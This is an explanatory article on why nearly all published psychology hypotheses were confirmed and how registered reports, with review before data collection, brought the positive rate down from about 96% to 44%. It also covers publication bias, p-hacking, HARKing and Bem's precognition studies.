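# Registered reports and the drop in positive findings in psychology

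## Why almost every published hypothesis in psychology was confirmed, 1959 to 2011

A registered report is a scientific article whose research question, methods and analysis plan are reviewed before anyone knows the results. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the data show. Psychologists took up the format in the 2010s, after many of them had come to distrust a literature in which researchers' predictions almost never failed. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of standard papers, which journals accept after seeing the results, and in 44% of registered reports.

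The 96% is the more surprising of those two numbers. Human behaviour is complicated, and experiments fail for mundane reasons such as a confusing questionnaire, so researchers who test open questions should be wrong fairly often. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, calls this long-standing record a winning streak and sees only two ways to explain it: psychologists' theories are always right, or the published record favours successes.

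### Counting the confirmations

In 1959, Theodore Sterling published the best-known early count of significant results. Among the 1955 articles in four leading psychology journals that used significance tests, about 97% had a significant result. In *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) interpret this as support for the articles' central hypotheses. A significant result can also contradict a prediction, so the figure may slightly overstate how often predictions were confirmed. Smart later examined the same four journals for 1962 and found that the share of articles without a significant result had risen from 2.7% to 8.7%, so more than 90% still had one.

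Half a century after Sterling, Fanelli (2010) surveyed a much broader literature in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*. Fanelli searched all 10,837 journals in the Essential Science Indicators database for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and took a random sample wherever a discipline had more than 150 matching papers. Fanelli read each abstract or full text to see whether the authors concluded that the data supported their hypothesis. Full or partial support counted as positive, and if a paper tested several hypotheses, only the first was counted. Of 2,434 papers in 20 disciplines, 84% were positive. Psychology and psychiatry, which the database treats as one discipline, had the highest share at 91.5%, and space science the lowest at 70.2%.

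The method has weaknesses. Fanelli coded the papers alone and knew each one's field, though an untrained assistant who scored 20 papers agreed on 18 of them. The search phrase could also bias the sample if researchers in some fields write that they "tested the hypothesis" mainly when the results supported it. But *Why a Confirmation Strategy Dominates Psychological Science* describes a similar result from an analysis that did not depend on the phrase. In 23 years of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 91.3% of the reported studies supported an existing theory. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* summarises a later, larger study by Fanelli of 4,656 papers from all fields, in which the positive share grew from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007.

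### What share of results should be positive?

A high success rate is suspicious only if there is reason to expect a lower one, and basic probability theory provides that reason. Suppose a psychologist thinks that background music improves memory, and randomly assigns people to learn a list of words with music or in silence. A hypothesis test starts by assuming that music makes no difference, which is called the null hypothesis. The psychologist then calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one in the data. If the p-value is below a threshold, by convention 5%, the psychologist calls the result statistically significant and rejects the null hypothesis.

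The threshold is the significance level. It fixes how often the test goes wrong when there is nothing to find: if music has no effect, one experiment in 20 will still give a significant result, a false positive. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists, and it grows with the size of the effect and the number of participants. The last ingredient is the base rate, the share of all the hypotheses under test that are true. Positive results then come from two places, true hypotheses that the test detects and false ones that get through by chance:

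**share of positive results = base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × significance level**

If half of psychologists' hypotheses are true and their studies have 50% power, the true half contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and the false half contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. The expected share is 27.5%. Other assumptions, with the significance level kept at 5%, give these shares:

| Base rate | Power 35% | Power 50% | Power 80% | Power 96% |
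|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 27.5% | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| 80% | 29% | 41% | 65% | 77.8% |
| 100% | 35% | 50% | 80% | 96% |

Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, a 96% positive rate would need 96% power, as the bottom row shows. The positive rate is a weighted average of power and the significance level, so it can never exceed power.

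This means that the more flattering explanation cannot fully explain the run of confirmed hypotheses. Fanelli considers whether researchers in the social sciences might pick hypotheses that are likelier to be true, because they have watched people all their lives and often have preliminary results before the formal test. That may well happen, but it only moves a field down the rows of the table. To explain the run, the field would also have to be in the right-hand column.

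Researchers who have examined psychology's statistical power consider it too low to explain the field's rate of positive results. Fanelli describes power as typically low in social and behavioural research, and notes that if power alone determined the rate, the physical sciences should have reported at least as many positive results as psychology. In a 2019 conference talk, *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel said the field's "notoriously low" power and its high rate of positive results were "at odds with each other". Motyl and colleagues collected more than 1,000 p-values from social psychology journals in 2017. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Positive Risk in Psychological Science* (2021), nearly all of the main tests in that sample rejected the null hypothesis, but the studies' actual power was much lower.

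A study with 20 people in each of two groups has about 34% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call medium-sized. Reaching 96% power takes about 110 people per group. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) called their earlier recommended minimum of 20 per group "comically low", because studies with groups that small cannot reliably show that men are heavier than women. It takes at least 50 per group to consistently show that people who like eggs eat egg salad more often than people who dislike them.

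The formula describes a single test, but a paper may contain several. Because Fanelli counted partial support as positive, a hypothesis with three independent tests at 50% power had an 87.5% chance of at least one success. Some of the 91.5% may come from this, but it cannot explain the articles, also common, in which nearly every experiment worked. Four experiments at 50% power will all succeed only one time in 16. In *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science*, Francis, Tanzman and Matthews (2014) examined the psychology articles with four or more studies that *Science* published between 2005 and 2012. Of the 18 articles they could analyse, 15 reported too many successes given their own effect sizes and sample sizes.

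### Publication bias, p-hacking and HARKing

If the studies people run cannot succeed 96% of the time, something must raise the success rate before the results reach readers. Psychologists have named three such causes, each of which acts at a different stage of a study.

Publication bias arises once a study's results are in, because positive results are more likely to be published. If two laboratories run the same experiment on music and memory, one may find an effect and publish it, while the other finds none and never writes it up. Readers then see only the successful study. Editors and reviewers can make this selection, but Syed and Frankenhuis point out that authors also make it for them by guessing what a journal will accept. In medicine, the bias can be measured by using trial records to compare finished studies with published ones. *Implementing open science and reproducible research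 practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with only 48% of negative ones.

Under the assumptions that gave 27.5%, 1,000 psychology studies would produce 275 positive results and 725 negative ones. For publication bias alone to make the published record 96% positive, all 275 positive studies would have to be published, along with only about 11 of the negative ones. If the bias were as strong as it was for antidepressant trials, under half of the published studies would be positive. Either psychologists discarded nearly all their negative results, or fewer of their studies looked negative after they had analyzed the data.

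P-hacking produces the second outcome. It happens during data collection and analysis, when a researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that gives a statistically significant result. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a breathing exercise reduces anxiety might measure anxiety with three questionnaires and report whichever one shows a difference. If the exercise does nothing and the questionnaires are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, though the paper will still state a significance level of 5%. The researcher may not feel dishonest, because there is usually a respectable reason to prefer one questionnaire.

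HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", means writing up a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. For example, a team might expect caffeine to improve memory and find no overall difference, but notice that older participants did better with it. The team then writes an introduction arguing that caffeine ought to help older people in particular. The data have not changed, but a failed prediction is now reported as a confirmed one. Fanelli's discussion suggests that a preference for significant results does not by itself favour confirmed hypotheses, because a significant effect in the wrong direction would also meet that preference. Authors can turn that effect into a confirmation by changing the hypothesis to fit it.

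Publication bias, p-hacking and HARKing reinforce one another. Syed and Frankenhuis hold that researchers do the latter two mainly because they need significant results to get published. On this view, publication bias distorts the literature directly and also creates the pressure to p-hack and HARK.

### Precognition and "When I'm Sixty-Four"

Little of this was new in 2011. Sterling's paper was more than 50 years old, and psychologists had read such warnings but mostly kept working as before. Two articles published that year made that harder to do.

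Bem (2011), in *Feeling the Future*, reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants on whether future events can influence people in the present. He took familiar psychological effects and measured people's responses before the supposed cause occurred. In the first experiment, 100 Cornell undergraduates each guessed 36 times which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. The students guessed right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures, significantly above the 50% expected by chance, and 49.8% of the time for other pictures. In another experiment, people recalled more of the words that they would practise after the memory test. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the most prominent journals in the field, published them.

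This was careful work by the standards of the time. Bem set 100 participants as the usual minimum to have 80% power to detect an effect of the expected size, and included a section headed "The File Drawer" on results left out of the main account, among them a small experiment with chance-level results. But Bem still had choices in how to run and analyze the experiments. In the curtain experiment, 40 sessions used one mix of pictures and 60 used another. Bem also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would have doubled the p-values, leaving six of the nine experiments significant instead of eight.

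Bem's results persuaded few scientists that precognition exists. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* recounts that scientists were troubled because Bem had used the same procedures and statistics as many other social psychologists. According to Wiseman and Watt (2026) in *Study preregistration*, critics reasoned that if these methods could produce evidence for something that almost certainly does not exist, much of the mainstream research that used them might be equally spurious.

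Later replications support the doubts about Bem's result. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists seven failed attempts and one with mixed results. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated the curtain experiment using a design agreed on by a panel of 15 believers and 14 sceptics, and recorded 49.89% correct guesses. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) reported the mixed results in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, after testing 26,483 people in three studies. One study found significantly fewer correct guesses than chance, the opposite of Bem's claim, and the next study, the largest of the three, found no difference from chance.

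The other article of 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn's *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how such results could arise without fraud. They set out to confirm a hypothesis that could not be true. They had 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, and then give their dates of birth. In a write-up that was accurate throughout, they reported that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, after statistical adjustment for the age of each student's father (p = .040).

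Simmons and colleagues then printed the same study again with the omissions restored. They had in fact tested 34 students and used three songs, one of which they had left out of the first version. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked many other questions, including participants' political orientation, the square root of 100 and which Canadian quarterback had won an award. The difference was significant when they adjusted for father's age, but far from significant without that adjustment (p = .33).

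To find out how much damage ordinary flexibility does, they simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed and applied common practices to each:

| Practice | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjusting, or not, for gender and its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
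| Dropping, or not, one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Checking the data more often produces more false positives. When there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests after every addition to each group and gives up at 50 will still find a significant effect 22% of the time. In a survey that the paper cites, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at the results to decide when to stop collecting data. Seven years later, Simmons and colleagues recalled that everyone had thought dropping measures, conditions and participants was wrong only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk", and that they had done it themselves.

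In the worst case simulated, p-hacking raised the false positive rate from 5% to 60.7%. If half of all hypotheses are true and researchers detect every true effect, the formula then gives a positive rate of about 80%. That is still lower than the rates Sterling and Fanelli found, so on these assumptions unpublished failures or rewritten hypotheses must account for the difference.

As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed in 2011 that authors state their rule for ending data collection and report every measure, condition and exclusion. They conceded that this would do nothing about experiments that researchers never submit. They thought a public repository for all studies, successful or not, might help with those, but they could not see how anyone would enforce it.

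## How registered reports work and where the format came from, 1976 to 2026

Registered reports address the problem of experiments that researchers never submit by having the journal decide whether to publish before the results exist. A disappointing result then cannot lead to rejection, so researchers have much less reason to withhold the paper. Psychologists had been suggesting this since the 1960s, and by 1976 one small journal was doing it.

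### The European Journal of Parapsychology

In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed a system for evaluating research "based only on the procedures employed". Reviewers who thought a study's procedures were good enough to support a conclusion could not reject it because the results looked inconclusive. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, say this may be the earliest proposal of its kind. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe several more from the next quarter-century. Most aimed to reduce publication bias, but Weiss argued in 1989 that early review would stop researchers from wasting time on poor studies. Psychology journals of the time adopted none of these proposals.

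Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at the University of Utrecht, had meanwhile set out his own version in a lecture in November 1974. Researchers would write the whole paper except the results and their interpretation, and would run the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish the paper whatever the results. Johnson thought this would prevent selective reporting and stop researchers from changing their hypotheses to fit the data, which psychologists now call HARKing. In 1975 he and his colleague Sybo Schouten founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. From November 1976 its stated policy was to accept or reject papers before researchers collected the data.

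The editors applied the policy loosely. They gave priority to papers submitted in advance but also published ordinary ones. They reviewed each registered paper only once and did not check the finished article against its plan. The last registered report appeared in the 1992–93 volume, so the journal had published both kinds of paper for about 17 years, which allowed Wiseman and colleagues to compare them.

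They took every experimental paper from those years that tested for psychic ability. An assistant removed the page that identified the registered papers and shuffled the papers. Two of the researchers then independently counted how many of each experiment's formal hypotheses had a significant result. The team left out 19 experiments, 15 of them because the people who ran the experiment had described a flaw that undermined all of it.

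| | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 25 | 35 |
| Experiments | 31 | 60 |
| Hypotheses tested | 131 | 232 |
| Significant results | 11 (8.4%) | 66 (28.4%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.0% to 16.8% | 21.5% to 36.4% |

Parapsychology suits this comparison unusually well because most scientists think they know what share of its hypotheses are true. If psychic powers do not exist, that share is zero, and only about 5% of tests should be significant. Only the registered papers' result is compatible with that figure. In mainstream psychology, registered reports might have fewer positive findings simply because researchers use them to test riskier hypotheses. That explanation is weak in parapsychology, where every hypothesis is probably false.

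A difference in the quality of the experiments could still explain the gap. A careless experiment can give significant results without any psychic powers, for instance if participants can glimpse the answer. Researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may have been more careful. Wiseman and colleagues did not compare the two groups on design or power, but they found no sign that the papers' subject (extrasensory perception or moving things with the mind) or publication date accounted for the difference. As far as they know, the journal did not keep the original plans, so nobody can check how closely the researchers followed them. Wiseman and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial, which seems right.

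### The launch at Cortex and the spread to other journals

Mainstream psychologists later came up with the same idea without knowing about Johnson's journal. In 2012 Chris Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, joined the editorial board of *Cortex*, a journal of neuroscience and psychology, and suggested that it review studies before data collection. Editors at *Perspectives on Psychological Science* independently proposed the same thing that year. Both journals and *Social Psychology* began offering the format in 2013. Chambers and another psychologist, Marcus Munafò, also published an open letter urging other journals to follow, and many psychologists signed it.

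Medicine already used parts of the format. US law had required researchers to register certain clinical trials since 1997, and a few medical journals, including *The Lancet*, had reviewed trial plans in advance. According to Chambers and Tzavella, none of these journals promised to publish the results. Registered reports combined early review with a promise to publish.

Chambers (2019) counted three adopting journals at the end of 2013, 41 at the end of 2016 and 154 at the end of 2018. Published reports lagged behind adoption. In *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018) found 91 adopting journals and 91 finished registered reports as of February 2018. A few years later, Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 journals and 483 finished reports, but only 81 of the journals had published any.

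Over 300 journals have offered registered reports, according to the list on the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* web page. The American non-profit's total includes journals that offered the format only for a single special issue. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* used the same list to count journals that offered it as a regular option, and found 278 in July 2023, a tiny share of all academic journals. *Opening the Door to Registered Reports*, a census of adopting journals between 2013 and 2020, also describes earlier evidence that submission rates were still relatively low.

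### One study from plan to publication

Suppose the psychologist who thinks that background music improves memory decides to test this in a registered report. The psychologist plans to have 172 students learn 30 words, half of the students with instrumental music playing and half in silence, and to count how many words each student remembers ten minutes later.

The psychologist writes the introduction, methods and analysis plan, and sends them to a journal as a Stage 1 manuscript. In a cover letter, the psychologist must confirm that funding and ethics approval are in place and that the study could start promptly. Without this rule, researchers could ask journals to review any number of studies that they had no means of running.

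Reviewers then judge whether the hypothesis follows from the theory and whether the study can test it. They also look for choices that the plan leaves open. The psychologist's plan excludes "inattentive" students, and a reviewer points out that this could mean almost anything once the scores are in. The psychologist replaces it with a rule to exclude anyone who gets two of three questions about the instructions wrong. Some decisions must wait for the data, such as which test to use if the scores are very unevenly distributed. The plan covers these with rules of the form "if we see A, we will do B". This step is the main safeguard against p-hacking, because a researcher who has committed to one analysis cannot quietly switch to another after seeing the results.

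Many of the journals require at least 90% power, and 86 students per group give 90% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. The psychologist took that effect size from published studies. A reviewer objects that publication bias has probably inflated that figure and that an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would still be worth detecting. Detecting the smaller effect with 90% power takes about 235 students per group.

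The psychologist must also decide what to conclude if music makes no significant difference. A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too imprecise, so Chambers and Tzavella advise reviewers to ask for a method that can support a claim of no effect. One such method is an equivalence test, which tests whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The psychologist sets the margin at 0.3 standard deviations in either direction and raises the sample to 250 students per group, nearly three times as many as in the first draft. This gives both tests slightly more than 90% power.

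Larger samples alone would not explain the low rate of positive results in registered reports. They increase statistical power, which sets the maximum rate of positive results, so registered reports should confirm more hypotheses than standard papers if power were the only difference.

Reviewers also want evidence that the experiment can detect an effect. The psychologist decides to show ten of the words twice, because people reliably remember repeated words better. If the students do not, there is a problem with the memory test, and a null result for music would mean little. The psychologist also states in the plan that the test is invalid if nearly everyone remembers nearly every word, because music could not then improve their scores. These checks must be independent of the main hypothesis, and the authors must specify them before the results are known. Otherwise an editor who disliked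 a null result could later reject the paper on the grounds that the researcher had run the study badly.

When the reviewers and editor are satisfied, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, which commits it to publishing the article whatever the results if the psychologist follows the plan and draws conclusions that the evidence supports. This step blocks publication bias at the journal and weakens the motive for p-hacking, because publication no longer depends on a significant result. The psychologist then files the accepted plan in a public repository, where it can stay private until the article is finished, and begins to collect data.

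Halfway through, the university closes the laboratory for repairs, and the psychologist wants to move the remaining sessions to another building. According to Syed and Frankenhuis, the psychologist should write to the editor. The editor may approve the change, consult the reviewers or, if the change is serious enough, withdraw the acceptance. Here the editor approves the move, provided the article reports it.

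The students who heard music remember slightly more words, by 0.05 standard deviations. Students remember repeated words better, as expected, so the memory test worked. The difference for music is not significant, and the equivalence test rules out an effect as large as 0.3 standard deviations. The psychologist adds these results and a discussion to the original manuscript and submits it for Stage 2 review.

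The introduction and hypothesis must stay as they were, which prevents HARKing. Reviewers check that the psychologist followed the plan, that the validity checks succeeded and that the conclusions fit the evidence. They cannot reopen the theory or the methods. If a reviewer now thinks the music was too quiet, the psychologist may have to discuss this as a limitation, but the editor will not reject the article for it unless everyone agrees the error was severe. Rejection at this stage is rare. Chambers and Tzavella put the rate at zero for three journals where Chambers handles registered reports.

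While looking through the data, the psychologist notices that students who play an instrument did remember more words with music. A standard paper could easily have presented this as its hypothesis. A registered report can include it in a separate section labelled exploratory, but the abstract can't mention it without also giving the planned result. Readers can then treat it as an idea for another study.

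### What the format leaves open

A researcher could cheat by running the experiment first and submitting the plan afterwards. Journals guard against this by requiring authors to certify that they had collected no data beyond any declared pilot work. The Center for Open Science also describes laboratory logs and shared data files, whose dates must fall after the plan was accepted. Reviewers nearly always ask for changes to the design, and someone who had already finished the study would have to lie again to make them. These safeguards make this kind of fraud harder, but they do not stop a researcher from inventing data after acceptance.

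A weak theory can also survive a registered report, because reviewers can make the test of a hypothesis precise without improving the idea behind it. Syed and Frankenhuis argue that most theories in their own field, developmental psychopathology, are so loosely specified that almost any pattern of data could count as support. A registered report can fix in advance which pattern would count in one study, but supporters of the theory can still reinterpret it afterwards. Reviewers also do not always insist on precision. Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that many registered reports lack the information needed to identify their specific hypotheses.

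Authors can also withdraw a paper after in-principle acceptance, for example to take a striking result to a more prestigious journal. Many journals will then publish a notice with the abstract of the plan and a short explanation, so the study is still on record. Withdrawals could distort the share of positive results among published registered reports. Compared with all studies that began as registered reports, the share will be too low if authors take their best findings elsewhere and too high if they abandon disappointing studies before Stage 2.

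Readers can detect departures from a study's plan only if the plan is public, and at first many plans were not. When *Cortex* launched the format, it did not require authors to make accepted plans public, and other journals copied its rules. In 2018, only half of 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format required public registration. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 87% of the 213 permanent adopters with published policies either published the plan or required authors to register it publicly.

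Registered reports prevent editors from selecting studies by their results, but an editor who finds a topic dull or unwelcome can still reject the plan at Stage 1. *PLOS Biology* and *Nature Human Behaviour* ask reviewers to judge the importance of the research question, while *Cortex* asks only whether the question is scientifically valid.

### Funders, existing data and review outside journals

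The invented study fits the format easily because it is a single laboratory experiment with new data. Much psychological research uses existing data, such as surveys that have followed the same children for decades. Researchers can propose a registered report on such data, but they may already have seen some of it and know roughly what it will show. Syed and Frankenhuis recommend a section in which authors describe their prior knowledge of the data. Other safeguards include holding back part of the dataset until the plan is final, or giving the analysis to someone who does not know which group is which. At least one journal published by Cambridge University Press accepts authors' own certification as evidence, so readers have to trust them. Reviewers can also fix less when the data already exist, because it is too late to correct a fatal flaw in, for example, how a study measured anxiety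 in 1995.

In a looser variant, results-blind review, researchers can finish the study first, and reviewers and editors then assess it without seeing the results. This works against publication bias and doesn't delay the research. But the researchers have already seen their results, so they can still p-hack and HARK. At least 13 journals had adopted results-blind review by the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review.

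*Royal Society Open Science* applies the format to replications under the principle that a journal should publish sound attempts to repeat any finding it has published, whatever the results. The psychologist Sanjay Srivastava called this the "Pottery Barn rule", after the idea that a shop's customers must pay for what they break. Reviewers judge mainly whether the method is sound and close to the original. They cannot reject a replication because they consider the original question unimportant.

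Some funders have formed partnerships with journals. A researcher normally has to satisfy a funder and then a journal, each with its own reviewers. In a partnership, both assess the same plan at about the same time, and a successful applicant receives funding and in-principle acceptance together. *PLOS ONE* and the Children's Tumor Foundation began a trial of this in 2017, and *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* has worked with Cancer Research UK. The arrangement also gives the funder some assurance that the work it pays for will be published. An ordinary grant application is a poor substitute for a registered plan, because it usually only outlines the methods and researchers often depart from it.

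Peer Community in Registered Reports (PCI RR) separates review from journals. According to its *Guide for Reviewers*, it reviews preprints (papers that authors post online themselves) in fields from medicine to the humanities. If a study passes both stages, its authors can leave it as a reviewed preprint or publish it in a journal. Participating journals accept these papers without further review. New editors must pass a two-hour entrance test. This is a sensible precaution, because Syed and Frankenhuis trace many of the problems they have seen to editors who did not understand the format.

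Journals are still adopting and adapting the format. In its guidance, the *Journal of Consumer Research* calls an accepted Stage 1 paper a "contract". Authors must state what they will conclude from each possible result, including a null one, and how large a difference they would consider meaningful. They may plan follow-up studies that depend on the first result. The journal recommends the format for tests between competing theories, precise estimates of an effect, and field experiments that would be too expensive to repeat. It discourages using the format to "find an effect" unless the absence of that effect would also be informative, and it expects registered reports to make up a very small share of what it publishes.

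These criteria affect how to interpret comparisons with standard papers. A journal that accepts only questions whose answer is uncertain will tend to receive hypotheses that are less likely to be true, so positive results would fall somewhat even without any p-hacking. The same guidance also suggests that authors use pilot data to show that the predicted effect is likely, which would push the share of positive results up. The *Journal of Consumer Research* does not indicate which kind of hypothesis will be more common, and practice probably differs between journals.

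### Complaints about rigidity and delay

Researchers who submit a registered report can change the plan with the editor's agreement, register a series of experiments one at a time, and explore their data as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. They are therefore less bound to a plan that stops making sense than they often fear. Chambers and Tzavella report that almost all published registered reports contain unplanned analyses. Some journals are stricter. The *Journal of Consumer Research* allows only "a minimal amount" of unplanned analysis, reported briefly, and tells reviewers not to request more. Researchers who expect their most interesting findings to be surprises would do better with another format.

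The power requirement is a heavier burden. Recruiting 500 students is tedious, but most laboratories can't scan 500 brains. The Center for Open Science replies that underpowered studies harm science and that laboratories should combine their resources. That is a fair point about science as a whole, but it is little help to a researcher with one scanner and a small grant. *Royal Society Open Science* sets no minimum power and asks authors with limited resources to explain why their study would still be useful.

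Delay is the most serious practical objection, because researchers have to wait before starting. The Center for Open Science says a final Stage 1 decision takes about nine weeks on average, not counting the time authors spend on revisions. Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that Stage 1 review typically adds several months. That may rule out the format for someone on a one-year contract. Ethics committees can make the wait longer, since some approve only an exact procedure and must reapprove it each time a reviewer asks for a change.

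Much of the delay comes from finding reviewers and waiting for them, as an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. In 2020 *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists willing to review pandemic-related plans within 24 to 48 hours of accepting a request. The journal had received 17 submissions by April 2021. Stage 1 review took an average of 15 days in total, ranging from three to 44, and Stage 2 review of the six finished studies took about nine days. These figures also exclude the time authors spent on revisions. The reviewers were volunteers responding to an emergency, so few journals could expect to match this speed in ordinary times.

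PCI RR has tried to save time outside emergencies. Authors first submit a one-page summary, and the editor books reviewers for a fixed date, perhaps six weeks away. The authors write the full plan in the meantime, and the reviewers assess it within days of receiving it. This speeds up only the first round of review. Users seem pleased with the service, which scores 4.8 for speed on Cardiff University's *Registered Reports Community Feedback*, where authors and reviewers rate journals. But the score measures satisfaction, not how many days review takes, and comes from people who chose to leave a rating.

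There is some evidence that early-career researchers use the format even though they have the most to lose from a delay. At *Cortex*, PhD students and postdoctoral researchers were first authors of 78% of submitted registered reports, compared with 67% of a sample of standard submissions. These figures do not include early-career researchers who wanted to use the format but could not wait.

It is unclear whether registered reports take longer overall than standard papers. Research for a standard paper can start at once, but the paper may then go through several journals before one accepts it. *Cortex* rejects about 10% of registered reports at Stage 1 and about 90% of standard papers, so the initial wait for a registered report may save an author time later. Syed and Frankenhuis know of no good data on the total time for either route. A fair comparison would have to follow standard papers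 through every rejection and include papers that their authors abandoned.

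## The first counts of confirmed hypotheses, 2019 to 2021

By the autumn of 2018, journals had published enough registered reports for researchers to count how often their hypotheses were confirmed. Two teams did so within a few months of each other, both using a list of finished reports that the Center for Open Science maintains. Only one team also collected standard papers for comparison.

### Allen and Mehler's 296 hypotheses

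In *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, Allen and Mehler (2019) mostly advised early-career researchers. They warned that preregistration and registered reports can easily double the length of a project, but argued that a registered report gives a null result a much better chance of publication. They counted hypotheses to support this argument.

Allen and Mehler analyzed 113 of an initial 127 registered reports in psychology and biomedicine. They counted every distinct hypothesis that each report's authors had clearly stated in advance, and recorded whether the data supported it. The data did not support 179 of the 296 hypotheses (60.5%, 95% confidence interval 54.7% to 66.1%). Allen and Mehler classed every hypothesis as either supported or unsupported, so an experiment that was too imprecise to settle its question counts the same as one with strong evidence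 against the prediction.

Earlier estimates had put null findings at 5% to 20% of results in the standard literature. To be cautious, Allen and Mehler tested their own share of null findings against 30%, and it was still far higher (p < .001). The test treats the 296 hypotheses as independent, but hypotheses from the same paper often share participants and tend to fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates. Even if each of the 113 papers counted as only one independent result, the interval would run from about 51% to 69%.

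The 5% to 20% range is a bigger problem. Allen and Mehler had no comparison group of their own, so they took the range from other researchers' work. They first cited the wrong sources and gave the right ones seven months later in their *Correction* (2019). The right sources are Fanelli's later study of papers from all fields of science and a survey by Cristea and Ioannidis of p-values in the figures and tables of top science journals. A single hypothesis can generate many p-values, and a paper can contain many hypotheses, so these sources measure different things from the 60.5%.

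Allen and Mehler did not apply their rules to a comparison group of standard papers, so any strictness about what counted as support lowered the success rate of the registered reports alone. They acknowledged this problem by calling the comparison exploratory.

They also suggested that the difference could serve as an estimate of the "file drawer problem", in which researchers never publish their null results. Taken literally, this would mean that most null results go unpublished. Suppose 60.5% of all hypotheses fail and every success is published. For failures to make up only 20% of published results, about 84% of them would have to go unpublished. For failures to make up 5%, about 97% would.

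This estimate is valid only if researchers test the same kinds of hypotheses in both formats. According to EASE's *Registered reports and null findings* (2019), an early notice of the study, its authors acknowledged that researchers may deliberately choose registered reports for hypotheses they expect to fail. The formats also differ in their use of replications, which supplied just over half of the 296 hypotheses. Of the replication hypotheses, 66.0% were unsupported, compared with 54.5% of those in original research. Even the lower figure is well above 20%, so replications cannot account for most of the gap between formats.

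### 71 registered reports and 152 standard papers

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared registered reports in psychology with standard papers from the same years, a comparison group that had been missing. They preregistered their methods and predicted that the registered reports would have a lower positive rate.

To find standard papers, Scheel and colleagues reused Fanelli's method and searched 633 journals for variants of "test the hypothesis". In a conference talk in March 2019, Scheel said they had drawn 150 papers at random from the results for 2013 to 2018, the period in which psychology journals had offered registered reports. They then excluded eight that did not test a hypothesis or that they could not code for other reasons.

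They did not use the search phrase for registered reports. The Center for Open Science's list had 152 entries at the time, and 81 were left after the team removed papers outside psychology and papers that might not be registered reports. They excluded another 13 for the same reasons as the eight standard papers. Both samples had grown slightly by the time Scheel and colleagues published the final article in 2021:

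| First hypothesis supported | Standard papers | Registered reports |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 talk | 136 of 142 (95.8%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) |
| 2021 article | 146 of 152 (96%) | 31 of 71 (44%) |
| 95% confidence interval, 2021 figures | 92% to 98% | 33% to 55% |

The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit the reported percentages and sample sizes. The intervals come from applying Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, to those counts. The 71 registered reports were all that the team could identify in psychology as of November 2018, so their interval matters mainly for generalising to later registered reports.

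The team had chosen in advance a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the format made no difference. In the 2021 counts, 46 of the 223 papers did not support their first hypothesis. By chance, about 15 of those 46 would be registered reports, but 40 were. In the analysis for the 2019 talk, the test gave a probability below .0001.

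The team had also decided to reject their prediction if an equivalence test showed that the difference was smaller than six percentage points. The difference reported in the talk was 53 points, far above that threshold.

The new figure of 96% is slightly higher than Fanelli's 91.5%, so it doesn't suggest that the rate had fallen in standard papers, even though psychologists spent much of that period debating publication bias and p-hacking.

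The 44% also looks close to the 39.5% of hypotheses supported in Allen and Mehler's sample. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent samples, because the two teams used the same list about two months apart and many of the same papers must be in both.

### Deciding whether a hypothesis succeeded

The team also kept Fanelli's coding rules, under which only a paper's first hypothesis counts and partial support is enough for a positive result. A positive result need not be statistically significant. For example, if researchers predict that two groups will not differ and conclude that they do not, the paper is counted as positive.

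Scheel and colleagues' own article was not in the dataset, but it is an easy example of how the rule works. They predicted a lower positive rate in registered reports, found one, and said so in the abstract, so a coder would mark the paper as positive.

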